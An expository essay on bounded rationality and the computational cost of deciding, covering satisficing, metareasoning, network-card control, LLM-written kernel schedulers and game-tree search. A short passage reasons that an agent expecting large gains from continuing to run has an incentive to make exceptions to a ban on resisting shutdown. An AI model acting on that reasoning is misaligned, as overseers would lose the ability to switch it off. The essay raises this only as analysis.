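# The computational cost of decisions, and how bounded agents decide how to decide

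## What choosing by expected utility asks for and what it costs

The computational cost of a decision is the time, memory and energy that an agent spends on working out what to do. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Decision theorists have mostly left this cost out of their models and asked only which option is best given what the agent believes and wants. This does little harm when someone is choosing a sandwich, but a machine with a deadline, or anyone trying to look more than a few moves ahead, can spend more on working out what to do than the choice is worth. Such an agent also has to decide how much to think and by what method.

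### Expected utility and the size of the sums

The standard rule in decision theory is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, all added together. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, write it as

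EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that the choice c might lead to, P(o | c) is the probability of that outcome given the choice, and U(o) is its utility.

A driver on her way to a concert reaches a fork. The left road is quick but has a level crossing. There is a 0.8 probability that the barrier is up, which makes the trip worth 10 to her, and a 0.2 probability that it is down, in which case she misses the opening and the trip is worth −10. The left road's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The right road is slower and steadier, with an even chance of light traffic (worth 7) or heavy traffic (worth 4), so its expected utility is 5.5. Choosing by expected utility therefore means taking the left road, which is better by 0.5. To work this out, the driver needs four multiplications, two additions and a comparison.

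Expected utility becomes much harder to compute when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent has 10 options at each step and each option has 10 possible outcomes. That makes 100 branches per step, so after five steps there are 100^5, or 10^10, paths. A computer that evaluates a billion paths a second needs ten seconds to evaluate them all. At six steps it needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and at ten steps it needs more than 3,000 years. A computer a hundred times faster could look only one step further ahead in the same time.

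The beliefs used in the calculation also demand a lot of memory and computation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of a textbook on decision theory, imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. Unless its designers make further assumptions about how the propositions are related, the robot has to store a probability and a utility for each of the 2^50 combinations of true and false, which is more than two quadrillion numbers. Schwarz also imagines that someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anybody can say the winning words, "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic you already accept, but almost nobody except an ideal maximiser of expected utility would win the money.

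Much of this bulk comes from treating every path separately, which designers can often avoid. If the world has 100 possible states at a time, there are 100^10, or 10^20, histories of ten states. Most of them need no record of their own under the Markov assumption, where the next state depends only on the present one. Schwarz puts the number of remaining records at 990,100. A direct count gives 89,199 (99 for the first state and 9,900 for each of the nine transitions), but both figures are far below 10^20. He reports that such simplifications still generally do not make the calculation tractable, and that designers also ignore the distant future or settle for approximate answers.

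### A criterion is not a procedure

None of this shows that the rule itself is wrong. A criterion determines which choice is right, while a procedure is the steps an agent takes to reach a choice. Schwarz argues that the principle of maximising expected utility is only a criterion. It picks out which acts a rational agent performs, given her beliefs and desires, and doesn't specify what goes on inside her beforehand. Schwarz is replying to writers who take the principle to be a procedure as well. On their reading, a person walking to the shop for soap ought to stop at every pace to consider turning round, breaking into a run or checking her laces.

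In fact, calculating is often the wrong choice by this principle. Suppose the driver at the fork can also pull over and do the sum before setting off, and the delay lowers her utility by 1 unit. She would then take the left road, so pulling over is worth 6 − 1 = 5. That is less than taking either road immediately, even the right road, which she would reject after doing the sum. Schwarz sets a version of this as an exercise. In general, stopping to calculate is worse than immediately taking the option one would choose after calculating.

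This argument seems misleading, though, because it compares pulling over with an act that the driver can only identify by doing the sum. If she can't yet tell the roads apart and would otherwise toss a coin, her expected utility without calculating is 5.75, halfway between the two roads, and the sum is worth doing if it lowers her utility by less than 0.25. Schwarz notices this gap and says it is a puzzle how an agent could choose the best act every time without calculating, except by luck.

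Part of his answer is that methods requiring less computation often lead to the same act as calculating expected utility would. In an example he borrows from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a fielder can catch a ball without computing its trajectory. If she runs so that the angle between herself and the ball stays within a certain range, she will end up where it comes down. Habits and plans also reduce the need to deliberate. Few people deliberate about brushing their teeth, and a person who has already decided to go to the shop can carry on unless something surprising turns up.

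Schwarz also suggests that an agent can reduce the computation its decisions require by adjusting what it values. Someone who values obeying orders, or doing as her peers do, can quickly find her best act. This seems right, but it works partly by changing which act counts as best. Whether a soldier does well by following a foolish order depends on whether we judge by his utilities before or after he learned to value obedience.

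So the distinction answers the objection that expected utility must be the wrong rule because nobody could carry out the sums. But something still has to produce the choice in time. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where the decision to pull him clear is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds to reach. The fielder's rule is quick, but somebody or something had to arrive at it, and she still has to be using it when the ball goes up.

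### Reasoning about how much to reason

Computer scientists approach the practical question by separating two levels of reasoning. An agent reasons at the object level about what to do in the world, and at the meta level about which object-level reasoning to do and when to stop. Reasoning at the meta level is called metareasoning. In Schut and Wooldridge's chess example, "which opening should I play?" is an object-level question and "is the opening worth thinking about?" is a meta-level one.

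They also describe MYCIN, an early program that gave advice on diagnosing and treating infectious diseases. If a specimen took 48 hours to identify for certain, MYCIN reached no decision until then, even though the delay could harm the patient. A physician often has to act on the first signs of bacterial growth. A second program, TEIRESIAS, worked one level above MYCIN, assigning values to its rules and selecting which of them to run. It could also explain to the physician why MYCIN was waiting, so that she could intervene.

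The economist Herbert Simon had raised the general problem in the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found a complete lack of evidence that people perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity, and he suggested a simpler procedure that they might be following. He proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser who has limited knowledge and computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to a 1957 work in which Simon used it for this proposal.

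Simon's example is a man selling a house. The seller sets an aspiration level, say $15,000, counts any offer above it as satisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory offer to arrive. Simon calls this way of choosing satisficing, a compound of "satisfy" and "suffice". An obvious objection is that a $25,000 offer is better than a $16,000 one, though both are above the aspiration level. Simon answers, among other things, that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falling when they prove scarce.

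In an appendix, Simon works out how a seller who is rational in the full classical sense would set his acceptance price. On any day, the lowest offer he should accept equals what he can expect to get by refusing it and choosing optimally afterward. Suppose he has three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything below $15,000, so at the start of that day he can expect $16,000 on average. On the first day, then, he should hold out for $18,000. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the odds of every future offer, which is far more than the seller needs to know once he has a price in mind. A seller without those odds starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts his price until he gets an offer he will take.

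Looking for a clearly good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce computation. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in chess, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly good move. He tried this on only two positions, and his figures don't measure how good the chosen moves were.

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good instead kept maximisation and included deliberation costs in the calculation. He called the ordinary rule, which ignores those costs, Type I rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of Type II rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." The driver follows Type II rationality if she does the calculation when its deliberation cost is 0.1 and tosses a coin when it is 1.

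Simon had considered something like this in 1955 and rejected it. He wrote that if the cost of searching were measured in the same units as the pay-off, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but his central point was that the agent does not generally know these costs. This seems to be his real disagreement with Good, whose rule needs an estimate of what further thought will cost and what it will gain. A house-seller who does not know the odds of future offers probably cannot make that estimate either. Their views may have moved closer later, since Russell and Subramanian also quote a 1976 line of Simon's about finding the best decision "net of computational costs." Russell and Subramanian object to both versions that working out the ideal amount of thought is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, which could lead to a regress.

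### The right answer, too late

A program can satisfy the criterion in theory and still be useless. Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating. They think artificial intelligence researchers had mostly studied this kind of rationality, and they use chess to show what is wrong with it.

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Schwarz points out that two ideal players would therefore have no game to play, because one would resign before the first move or they would agree to a draw. A correctly written program that searched every line to the end would find a perfect move in any position, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Under tournament time limits, it would keep searching after its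 time ran out, because the search takes no account of the clock, and it would lose every game this way without having chosen a bad move.

Russell and Subramanian distinguish between computable and feasible functions. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, and feasible on a given machine if some program for that machine returns the output when it is due. Perfect chess is computable, but according to them no program can play it under tournament conditions on an ordinary personal computer.

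### Two ways to describe a program

We can describe the losing chess program as a player who knew the best move but ran out of time, or as a search routine with no code for reading the clock. The first is an agent-level description, which explains a system in terms of its beliefs, aims and choices, and the second is a code-level description, which explains it in terms of programs, running time and memory.

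A navigation app can be described at the agent level or at the code level. At the agent level, we say that the app believes there is a jam on the motorway and wants to get the driver home early, so it chooses the back road. At the code level, a program stores an estimated travel time for each road segment, repeatedly extends the quickest partial route until one reaches the driver's address, and draws that route on the screen. These steps take time and memory. People switch between the two descriptions without noticing, and this usually does no harm.

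The two descriptions differ when the program is slow. Suppose fresh traffic data arrive shortly before an exit, the search takes twelve seconds, and the car passes the exit after eight. Described as an agent, the app seems to have decided to stay on the motorway, but the code had decided nothing, because the search was still running and the old route was still on the screen. Russell and Subramanian's definitions allow for this. Their agent function maps everything an agent has perceived to what it does at each moment, which may be nothing if it is still computing. Their agent program is the code that produces this behaviour on a particular machine. These definitions don't match the two descriptions exactly, because an agent function contains only behaviour, with no beliefs or aims. But they do include the time the running code takes to choose. If we describe the app only in terms of reasons,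 we can easily mistake an unfinished calculation for a choice.

The eight cases that follow differ in how long the system has and in who bears the burden of choosing. A network card on a ten-gigabit connection and a program that picks which board-game moves to examine come first, because both are plainly code and we can count the resources they use. The regress comes next, since any method for choosing a method raises the question of how to choose that method. In the mail sorter case, the designer chooses beforehand by looking for the best program the machine can run, which Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality. Bets on whether a number is prime involve uncertainty that computation can remove but observation can't. After that come people who plan when they must give something up for each look, and language models that divide their thinking between questions. In these two cases,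 talk of beliefs and aims comes more naturally but is harder to check against the machinery. Programs that rewrite their own decision procedures come last, because the procedure doing the choosing is also one of the options.

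## Controlling a ten-gigabit network connection

A ten-gigabit network card sends ten billion zeros and ones down a wire every second. *Making decisions in a real computer*, posted to the discussion site LessWrong by whpearson in May 2017, argues that an artificial agent in charge of a computer has to decide what the card sends, though hardly anyone would call each zero or one a decision. According to the post, people picture such an agent either as a reasoner with goals or as a machine that handles data at great speed, and they have not fully joined the two pictures. An agent controlling a network card has to fit both, because whatever it concludes must reach the wire in time.

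### Thirty instructions for each bit

Pearson's agent has to send a 10-gigabit file, and it gets the most utility if it finishes in one second. Its processor carries out 300 billion instructions a second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. That leaves 300 billion ÷ 10 billion = 30 instructions for each bit. Thirty instructions might be enough for a very crude utility function, which gives 1 if the bit matches the next bit of the file and 0 if it doesn't. They are not enough to work out whether another file has become more important in the meantime.

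Pearson concludes that an agent gains little or nothing by deciding about several bits at once. An agent that decides on 64 bits at a time can use 1,920 instructions for each decision. But 64 bits can form 2^64 different strings, more than 18 quintillion, and Pearson objects that the agent would need the expected utility of every one.

This objection doesn't work. If utility adds up over the bits, then

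U(b₁, …, b₆₄) = u₁(b₁) + … + u₆₄(b₆₄)

where b₁ is the first bit, u₁(b₁) is what that bit contributes, and so on. Each term depends on a single bit, so the agent can pick the better value for each bit separately, and it has the best string after 128 evaluations. In practice utility doesn't quite add up, because one wrong bit usually makes the receiving card throw away the whole block that contains it. That makes the search easier still. The only strings worth sending are the next stretches of files that somebody wants. If five files are waiting, the agent has five options to compare, whether a stretch is 64 bits long or 12,000.

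Computers already send data in stretches like these, which engineers call packets. Ethernet, the standard for most wired networks, wraps each packet in a frame. The smallest frame, including the compulsory gap after it, takes as long to send as 672 bits, so a ten-gigabit connection carries at most about 14.88 million of them a second. Pearson's processor can run about 20,000 instructions for each. A full-size frame takes as long as 12,304 bits, so the connection carries at most about 813,000 a second, and the processor can run about 369,000 instructions for each.

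With 20,000 instructions, a program can look up where a packet is going and compare the priorities of several queues. It can't run the complex simulation of the world that Pearson thinks an intelligent agent might want. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is also far too slow. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh (2026), in *AKTS*, found that a small one took 13.5 milliseconds to give a one-digit answer. In that time the connection could carry about 200,000 of the smallest frames or 11,000 full-size ones. A computer also does other things besides sending, which reduces the instructions available. If one processor core out of thirty handles the network, each of the smallest frames gets only 672 instructions.

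So the argument still holds if we replace bits with packets. An agent can't consult everything it knows and wants each time it sends a packet, and any reasoning it does on the same processor leaves less capacity for sending.

### A slow overseer and a fast copier

The obvious remedy is to divide the work between two programs. A simple program copies the file to the card, and a higher-level program models the world and interrupts the copying when another file is worth more. The copying program can be described entirely at the level of its code. It reads from one place in memory and writes to another, and it would do the same if the file were worthless. Only the higher-level program has anything like beliefs and aims. If it runs on its own core, it can spend a second on a decision without delaying any packets.

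Pearson calls this elegant at first glance, but then supposes that the agent also has to stream webcam video for an important conference call. The file and the video share the connection, and video that arrives late is useless, so something has to choose between them packet by packet. Pearson says this again requires ten billion decisions a second. Deciding per packet requires between 813,000 and 14.88 million a second, which is still too many for the overseer.

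Ordinary computers solve this with quality-of-service software, which sorts packets by importance and sends the urgent ones first. The overseer can compare the expected utility of different settings, such as "video before files", and leave the software to apply them. But the software has to examine every packet. Pearson supposes that this takes more than 30 instructions per bit, which would keep the connection from running at full speed. He gives no measurement, and the figure seems far too high, since putting one full-size packet in the right queue would then take over 369,000 instructions. A much smaller overhead can still slow the connection when the packets are small. On the single core with 672 instructions available per frame, a program that needs 750 to sort and send each frame would reduce the speed to about nine gigabits a second.

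### Which program should have control

The overseer can therefore install either the quality-of-service program, which handles competing traffic, or the copying program, which is faster. To choose between them, Pearson compares the expected utility of having each in control.

Suppose that sending the file is worth 1 unit of utility per gigabit. The copying program sends 10 gigabits a second and the quality-of-service program sends 9. A video call is worth 5 units a second if it runs smoothly. It uses so little of the wire that we can ignore its share, but under the copying program it fails completely. Let p be the probability that a call is on in any given second. Then the expected utilities per second are

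EU(copying) = 10

EU(quality of service) = 9 × (1 − p) + 14 × p = 9 + 5p

The two are equal when p is 0.2. If calls are rarer than that, the overseer should install the copying program and let the occasional call fail. If they are more common, it should accept the slower connection.

An overseer could also watch for calls and swap programs when a call starts or ends. If it always had the right program in place, the expected utility would be 10 × (1 − p) + 14 × p = 10 + 4p, before subtracting the utility lost to watching and swapping.

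| Probability of a call | Copying program | Quality-of-service program | Right program every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Watching helps most when the two programs are evenly matched, but even then it adds only 0.8 units a second. If watching uses 0.5 units a second, it is worthwhile only when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. Outside that range, the overseer should pick one program and leave it running. Pearson's post ends with the open question of how often an agent should make decisions about control. In this small case, the answer depends on how uncertain the traffic is and how many units watching it uses.

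He also remarks that choosing a program is purely an internal change to the system, not a choice about an action. This seems mistaken, because installing a program is something the agent does, with outcomes that have probabilities and utilities. The sums above have the same form as those for the driver choosing between two roads. A reader of the post objected that there is no clear line between object-level and meta-level decisions, which matters more once programs can rewrite themselves. The choice of program is unusual because it settles much more than the driver's choice of one road. The overseer decides how the computer will handle millions of packets without considering any of them individually.

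### MacAskill's meta-decision theory

Pearson thinks the same choice arises for memory, processing and power as for network software. It also arises for decision theories, since a decision theory on a computer is a program too. One that waits for a formal proof of something unprovable will never return an answer. He suggests that control should perhaps go to whichever decision theory is expected to produce the most utility for the system, and he connects this idea to the work of the philosopher William MacAskill.

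In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) considers people who don't know which decision theory is correct. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A visible box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. An extremely reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both.

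Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you choose the act. People who take only the closed box almost always find $1 million in it, so on this theory you should take only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what your act causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in either case, so on this theory you should take both.

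MacAskill proposes to treat this disagreement like any other uncertainty. You give each theory T a probability of being correct, and weight its verdict on an act a by that probability:

MEU(a) = Σ P(T) × EU_T(a)

Suppose a million dollars is worth 100 units to you and $1,000 is worth 1. Taking one box is better by 99 units on the evidential theory, while taking both is better by 1 on the causal theory. If you are 98% sure of the causal theory, the expected advantage is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 for taking one box and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for taking both. The calculation therefore favours leaving the $1,000 behind, even though you are nearly certain that the correct theory favours taking it. This assumes both theories measure utility on the same scale, which seems reasonable here because they agree about almost every ordinary choice.

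MacAskill uses this to explain two judgements that seem to conflict. In one case, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. Most people judge that someone who enjoys smoking may as well smoke, as causal decision theory implies. In the other case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Most people judge that he shouldn't, as evidential decision theory implies, since pressing it would be a strong sign that he is about to kill himself. Someone who gives both theories some weight can consistently make both judgements, because the stakes according to evidential decision theory are far higher with the button than with the cigarette.

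In 2016 MacAskill thought that this kind of uncertainty strengthened the case for the causal approach. In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill and colleagues (2021) reached a conclusion that favours the evidential approach. If an altruistic agent's choice is correlated with those of enough other people, the stakes grow under the evidential theory but not under the causal one, so hedging favours acting as an evidentialist would.

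### Uncertainty is not cost

The problem with the network card is different from Newcomb's problem. The copying program and the quality-of-service program serve the same utility function, but one uses more instructions than the other. They don't reflect rival views about what makes a choice right. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no trouble with the card, though it could still be unsure about Newcomb's problem. Being certain of causal decision theory wouldn't give an agent more than 20,000 instructions for a small packet.

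MacAskill's formula also adds to the computation if an agent uses it as a procedure. The agent has to work out what every theory implies about every option and then combine the results, which takes longer than applying any one theory. The formula has no term for running time, so a theory gets the same weight whether it takes a microsecond or a century to return an answer.

Pearson acknowledges part of this. He says limited resources give a different reason for choosing between theories, and he would want a theory to stay in control for some time instead of deciding a single act. He also hasn't decided whether MacAskill's preference for the causal version carries over. He takes only the idea of moving up a level from MacAskill. The calculation he needs is closer to Good's Type II rationality, which accounts for the resources used in deliberation, with whole programs as the options.

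Pearson also hopes it will let an agent choose rules other than maximising utility, such as bans on lying, on murder, or on preventing people from turning the agent off. The agent would adopt and keep these rules because they achieve the most utility.

A rule without exceptions can be the best choice when exceptions are rare and take a lot of computation to find. Suppose one packet in a million is worth treating as an exception to the rule "video first", and spotting it gains 1,000 units of utility. If checking each packet uses up 0.01 units, a million checks use up 10,000, so the overseer should install the rule without checking for exceptions. But if the exception is worth a million units, the overseer should check every packet and give up the simple rule. Choosing rules by their utility therefore protects them best when little is at stake. A ban on resisting shutdown is probably less secure,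 because an agent that expects to achieve a lot by continuing to run has a great deal to gain from an exception.

A designer could change the utility function so that resisting shutdown is bad in itself. The new utility function would then make the rule safer, and choosing rules by utility would only save computation. Or the designer could prevent the overseer from ever removing the rule, which would then persist whether or not it achieved the most utility. In an earlier post, *Defining the normal computer control problem* (2017), Pearson suggested that the programs in a system he was developing could avoid some failures of utility maximisers because they weren't bound to maximise anything. This may be true of each program alone, but if an overseer keeps only the programs that produce the most utility, the whole system can end up behaving much like a maximiser.

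### Schedulers that run without their authors

Engineers already choose between a full-featured program and a fast one. Normally the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles each network packet and can filter and sort it. With kernel bypass, an application skips the kernel's network code and exchanges packets directly with the network card. Pearson cites an example from the internet company Cloudflare. Bypassing the kernel makes the application faster, but its programmers have to do without the kernel's network features or write their own.

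More recent research uses language models as the overseer. Most of it concerns the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs next and on which processor core. Scheduling events come every 1 to 10 microseconds, according to Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, so no language model can handle them individually. But Linux now lets users load their own scheduler into a running kernel after an automatic safety check, and a language model can choose or write one in advance.

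The choice can matter a great deal. In *Polymorph*, Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) compared Linux's default scheduler with several alternatives. One, which they call long-slice, gives every task 20 milliseconds at a time and never lets a newly woken task jump the queue. Another, wake-boost, uses 5-millisecond turns and does allow queue-jumping. They measured how much background work got done on a busy processor and, in a separate test, how long a database took to respond when it shared the processor with background jobs. The table shows the delay that 99% of requests stayed within.

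| Scheduler | Background work (thousands of units a second) | Database delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| Long-slice | 14.3 | 4,437 |
| Wake-boost | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Long-slice nearly doubles the background work and makes the database almost unusable, while wake-boost does the reverse. An overseer that knows which kind of work is coming can do much better than one that doesn't.

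Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, first asked a coding agent to write a basic scheduler. One attempt in three succeeded. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the resulting scheduler was slower than the default on some workloads. They then built a framework with tools for measuring workloads, a library of existing schedulers and a series of safety tests. Using it, the agents picked a scheduler under which the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast as under the default. For a set of batch jobs, the agents wrote a new scheduler that runs the longest job first, which cut the average completion delay by 20%. Writing it took about 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45 per workload. If the jobs had to wait for it, the first run would save time only if they took more than 12.5 minutes on average, though later runs could reuse the scheduler without writing it again. Zheng and colleagues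 ran each case three times and call their evaluation preliminary.

A larger test supports the general idea. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a separate scheduler for each of 120 combinations of machine, main task and competing task. The main task improved in all 120, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. For network services, improvement meant a shorter delay within which 99% of requests finished, and the average delay got worse in a few cases. When the database Redis competed with processor-heavy jobs, two handwritten schedulers did better than the generated one, which cut Redis's delay from 10.06 to 6.40 milliseconds.

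Zhang and colleagues had to specify more than the speed of the main task. A scheduler can make one service fast by starving everything else, and a language model given only that target may well write such a scheduler. They therefore accept a scheduler only if the background work also keeps up a minimum rate. The language model isn't involved once the scheduler is running, so it can't detect what the target left out.

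Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh bring the overseer back while the work is going on, but only to choose among schedulers. They load a small library of schedulers into the kernel and check them all beforehand. The language model then writes a single number to select one, and the switch takes 920 nanoseconds. If the number matches no scheduler, the kernel uses its default way of choosing a core. In their main test, a server faced steady traffic, then a burst, then steady traffic again. Switching got 97% as much background work done as the best scheduler for that purpose. During the burst, its median response time was 229 milliseconds, compared with 226 for the scheduler built for quick responses and 358 for the one best at background work.

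The switching commands in this test came from an oracle that knew the right choice, so these results show what a perfect overseer could achieve. When Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh asked three small language models to choose, each gave the same answer under high load and low load, and so was right exactly half the time. An overseer that never changes its answer is equivalent to a fixed scheduler with the added overhead of running a language model. Larger models might choose better, but they would usually take longer.

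A valid but wrong choice can also do damage before anyone corrects it. A reader of Pearson's earlier post gave the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed new code on its servers. One server still had an old program, and a signal from the new code caused it to buy and sell shares. In the 45 minutes before the firm stopped it, the program placed millions of bad orders and nearly bankrupted the company.

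Sysman and colleagues put a small conventional program, which runs faster than a language model, between the model and the kernel. An AI agent writes a scheduler once, with adjustable settings, and the program then tunes the settings as the work changes, adapting within 2.5 seconds. Across six workloads this improved on the default scheduler by a factor of 2.75 on average, compared with 2.27 for the best fixed alternative. They used the same approach for the page cache, which keeps recently used data in memory. Writing the self-tuning cache policy took about 16 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Having agents search for a policy on recorded data took 125 to 240 million tokens for each workload, and on new data the resulting policies raised throughput by at most 3%, compared with 8.4% for the self-tuning policy.

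## Choosing which moves to examine in a board game

A board-game program can control its own computation much more closely than a network card's overseer, which installs a program and then leaves it to handle millions of packets. Before each move, the board-game program examines positions that might arise later. After each one, it can choose another to examine or stop and play. Examining a position takes time and may change which move the program plays, but it doesn't move any pieces.

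Traditional game programs mostly decide in advance which moves to examine. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, score the resulting positions with an evaluation function (a quick estimate of how good a position is), and assume that each side will play its best move. Alpha-beta search, the standard version, also skips sequences of moves, or lines, that provably can't affect the result. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) argue that searching unpromising or predictable lines deeply is often wasteful. They credit I. J. Good with suggesting in 1968 that a chess program could select computations by how much each one is likely to improve its decision. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a formula and a working program in the late 1980s.

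### What one more computation is worth

Suppose a program has an estimate of the expected utility of each available move. If it stops now, it plays α, the move with the highest estimate. If it first performs a computation S, some estimates may change, and it plays α_S, the move with the highest estimate afterwards. In Russell and Wefald's account, as summarised by Liu (1999) in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, the benefit of S is U(α_S) − U(α), and its net value is that benefit minus the utility lost by spending time on it.

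The program can't know the benefit before it has done the computation, so it has to average over the possible results. On average, its estimate for α will be the same afterwards as it is now, because a program that expected the estimate to rise should already have raised it. The value of computation is therefore

VOC(S) = E[max m′ᵢ] − max mᵢ − cost(S)

where mᵢ is the present estimate for move i, m′ᵢ is the estimate after S, and E is the expected value over the results S might have.

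Suppose a program estimates move A at 0.6 and move B at 0.5. If examining B will change its estimate to either 0.45 or 0.55, the program will play A in both cases, so the examination only wastes computing time. If examining B is instead equally likely to change its estimate to 0.3 or 0.7, the program will switch to B half the time and gain 0.1 when it does, for an average benefit of 0.05 before accounting for the computing time. Examining A can also help. If A's estimate is equally likely to fall to 0.45 or rise to 0.75, the program will switch to B after a fall and gain 0.05, for an average benefit of 0.025.

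The value of a computation, before its cost is subtracted, is never negative, because the program can always ignore the result and play α anyway. This value can differ from how much information the computation provides. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) constructs a decision that depends on two unknown yes-or-no facts. Suppose, for example, that the first fact is equally likely to be true or false, and guessing it wrong loses 0.01. The second is true with probability 0.1, and guessing it wrong loses 1. Settling the first fact provides one bit of information, compared with 0.47 bits for the second. But settling the first prevents an expected loss of only 0.005, while settling the second prevents an expected loss of 0.1. A program that examined whatever it was most uncertain about would settle the first fact, even though settling the second is more valuable.

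### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

An example shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. Option A is worth 1/2 for certain. Option B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its success rate is unknown, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The program can simulate B any number of times, and each simulation either succeeds or fails. After s successes in n simulations, B's expected value is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

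Before any simulation, B is worth 1/2, the same as A. The first simulation has a 1/2 chance of success. If it succeeds, B's value rises to 2/3, and if it fails, B's value drops to 1/3 and the program takes A. The expected value of the best option after the simulation is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, a gain of 1/12. The first simulation is worth running if the computation it uses is worth less than about 0.083.

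Now suppose the first simulation succeeded. B is worth 2/3, and a second simulation would raise that to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lower it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. Even at 1/2, B is no worse than A, so the program has no reason to switch. The expected value of the best option after the second simulation is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before.

| Results so far | Value of B | Gain from exactly one more simulation |
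|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| One success | 2/3 | 0 |
| One success, one failure | 1/2 | 1/20 |

A myopic policy judges each computation as if it were the last one allowed. It stops after the first success, however low the computational cost of a simulation. But the program could plan to simulate B again, and then once more only if the second simulation fails. After one success and one failure, B is back at 1/2, and a third simulation gains 1/20. The program reaches that point with probability 1/3, so on average the plan gains 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/60 and takes 4/3 simulations. The plan is therefore worthwhile whenever the computational cost of a simulation is less than 1/60 ÷ 4/3 = 0.0125. If that cost is 0.01, the plan adds about 0.0033 to what the myopic policy achieves.

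The full definition of the value of computation avoids this mistake. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the total cost of the computations performed. This value is much harder to calculate because it depends on every later choice the program might make.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy performs another computation, the optimal policy does too. The myopic policy therefore never computes for too long, though it may stop too early. This holds because if one computation followed by stopping is better than stopping now, then a policy that may stop or continue after that computation must also be better than stopping now.

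### MGSS* and MGSS2

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, accepted the myopic error to get a fast program. Their algorithm, MGSS*, repeatedly estimates the net value of each available computation, performs the one with the highest value, and updates its estimates. When no computation has a positive net value, it plays the move that looks best. It estimates these values using what Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption, which treats each computation as if it were the last.

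Much of the saving comes from skipping positions that can't affect the choice. Suppose the best move so far is worth 5 points, and a second move allows the opponent three replies, which would leave the program with 2, 4 and 7 points. The opponent will choose the lowest, so the second move is worth 2. Examining the replies worth 4 and 7 can't raise that value. Examining the reply worth 2 might raise it, but only to 4, because the opponent would then switch to the next reply. The second move would still be worse than the first, so MGSS* can ignore all three replies. If the middle reply were worth 6 instead of 4, the program could gain up to 1 point by examining the lowest reply.

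The same position shows where the single-step assumption fails. The replies worth 2 and 4 might both turn out to be worth 6 on closer inspection, which would make the second move better. The program could discover this only by examining both replies, and examining either one alone has no value. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption is "untenable in general". Their program still beat alpha-beta at Othello with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

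MGSS* examined all the replies to a position at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes MGSS2, a version that examines them one at a time, so it can stop after the first few. This requires estimating the value of a position when only some of its replies have been examined. If the program has examined three of ten replies, the lowest value so far is probably too optimistic, because the opponent may have a better reply among the other seven. If each unexamined reply has a 10% chance of being worse for the program than any it has found, the chance that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. MGSS2 corrects the estimate using statistics from earlier Othello positions, and treats the replies as independent.

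Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches of two depths, again with the same evaluation function on both sides.

| Alpha-beta depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

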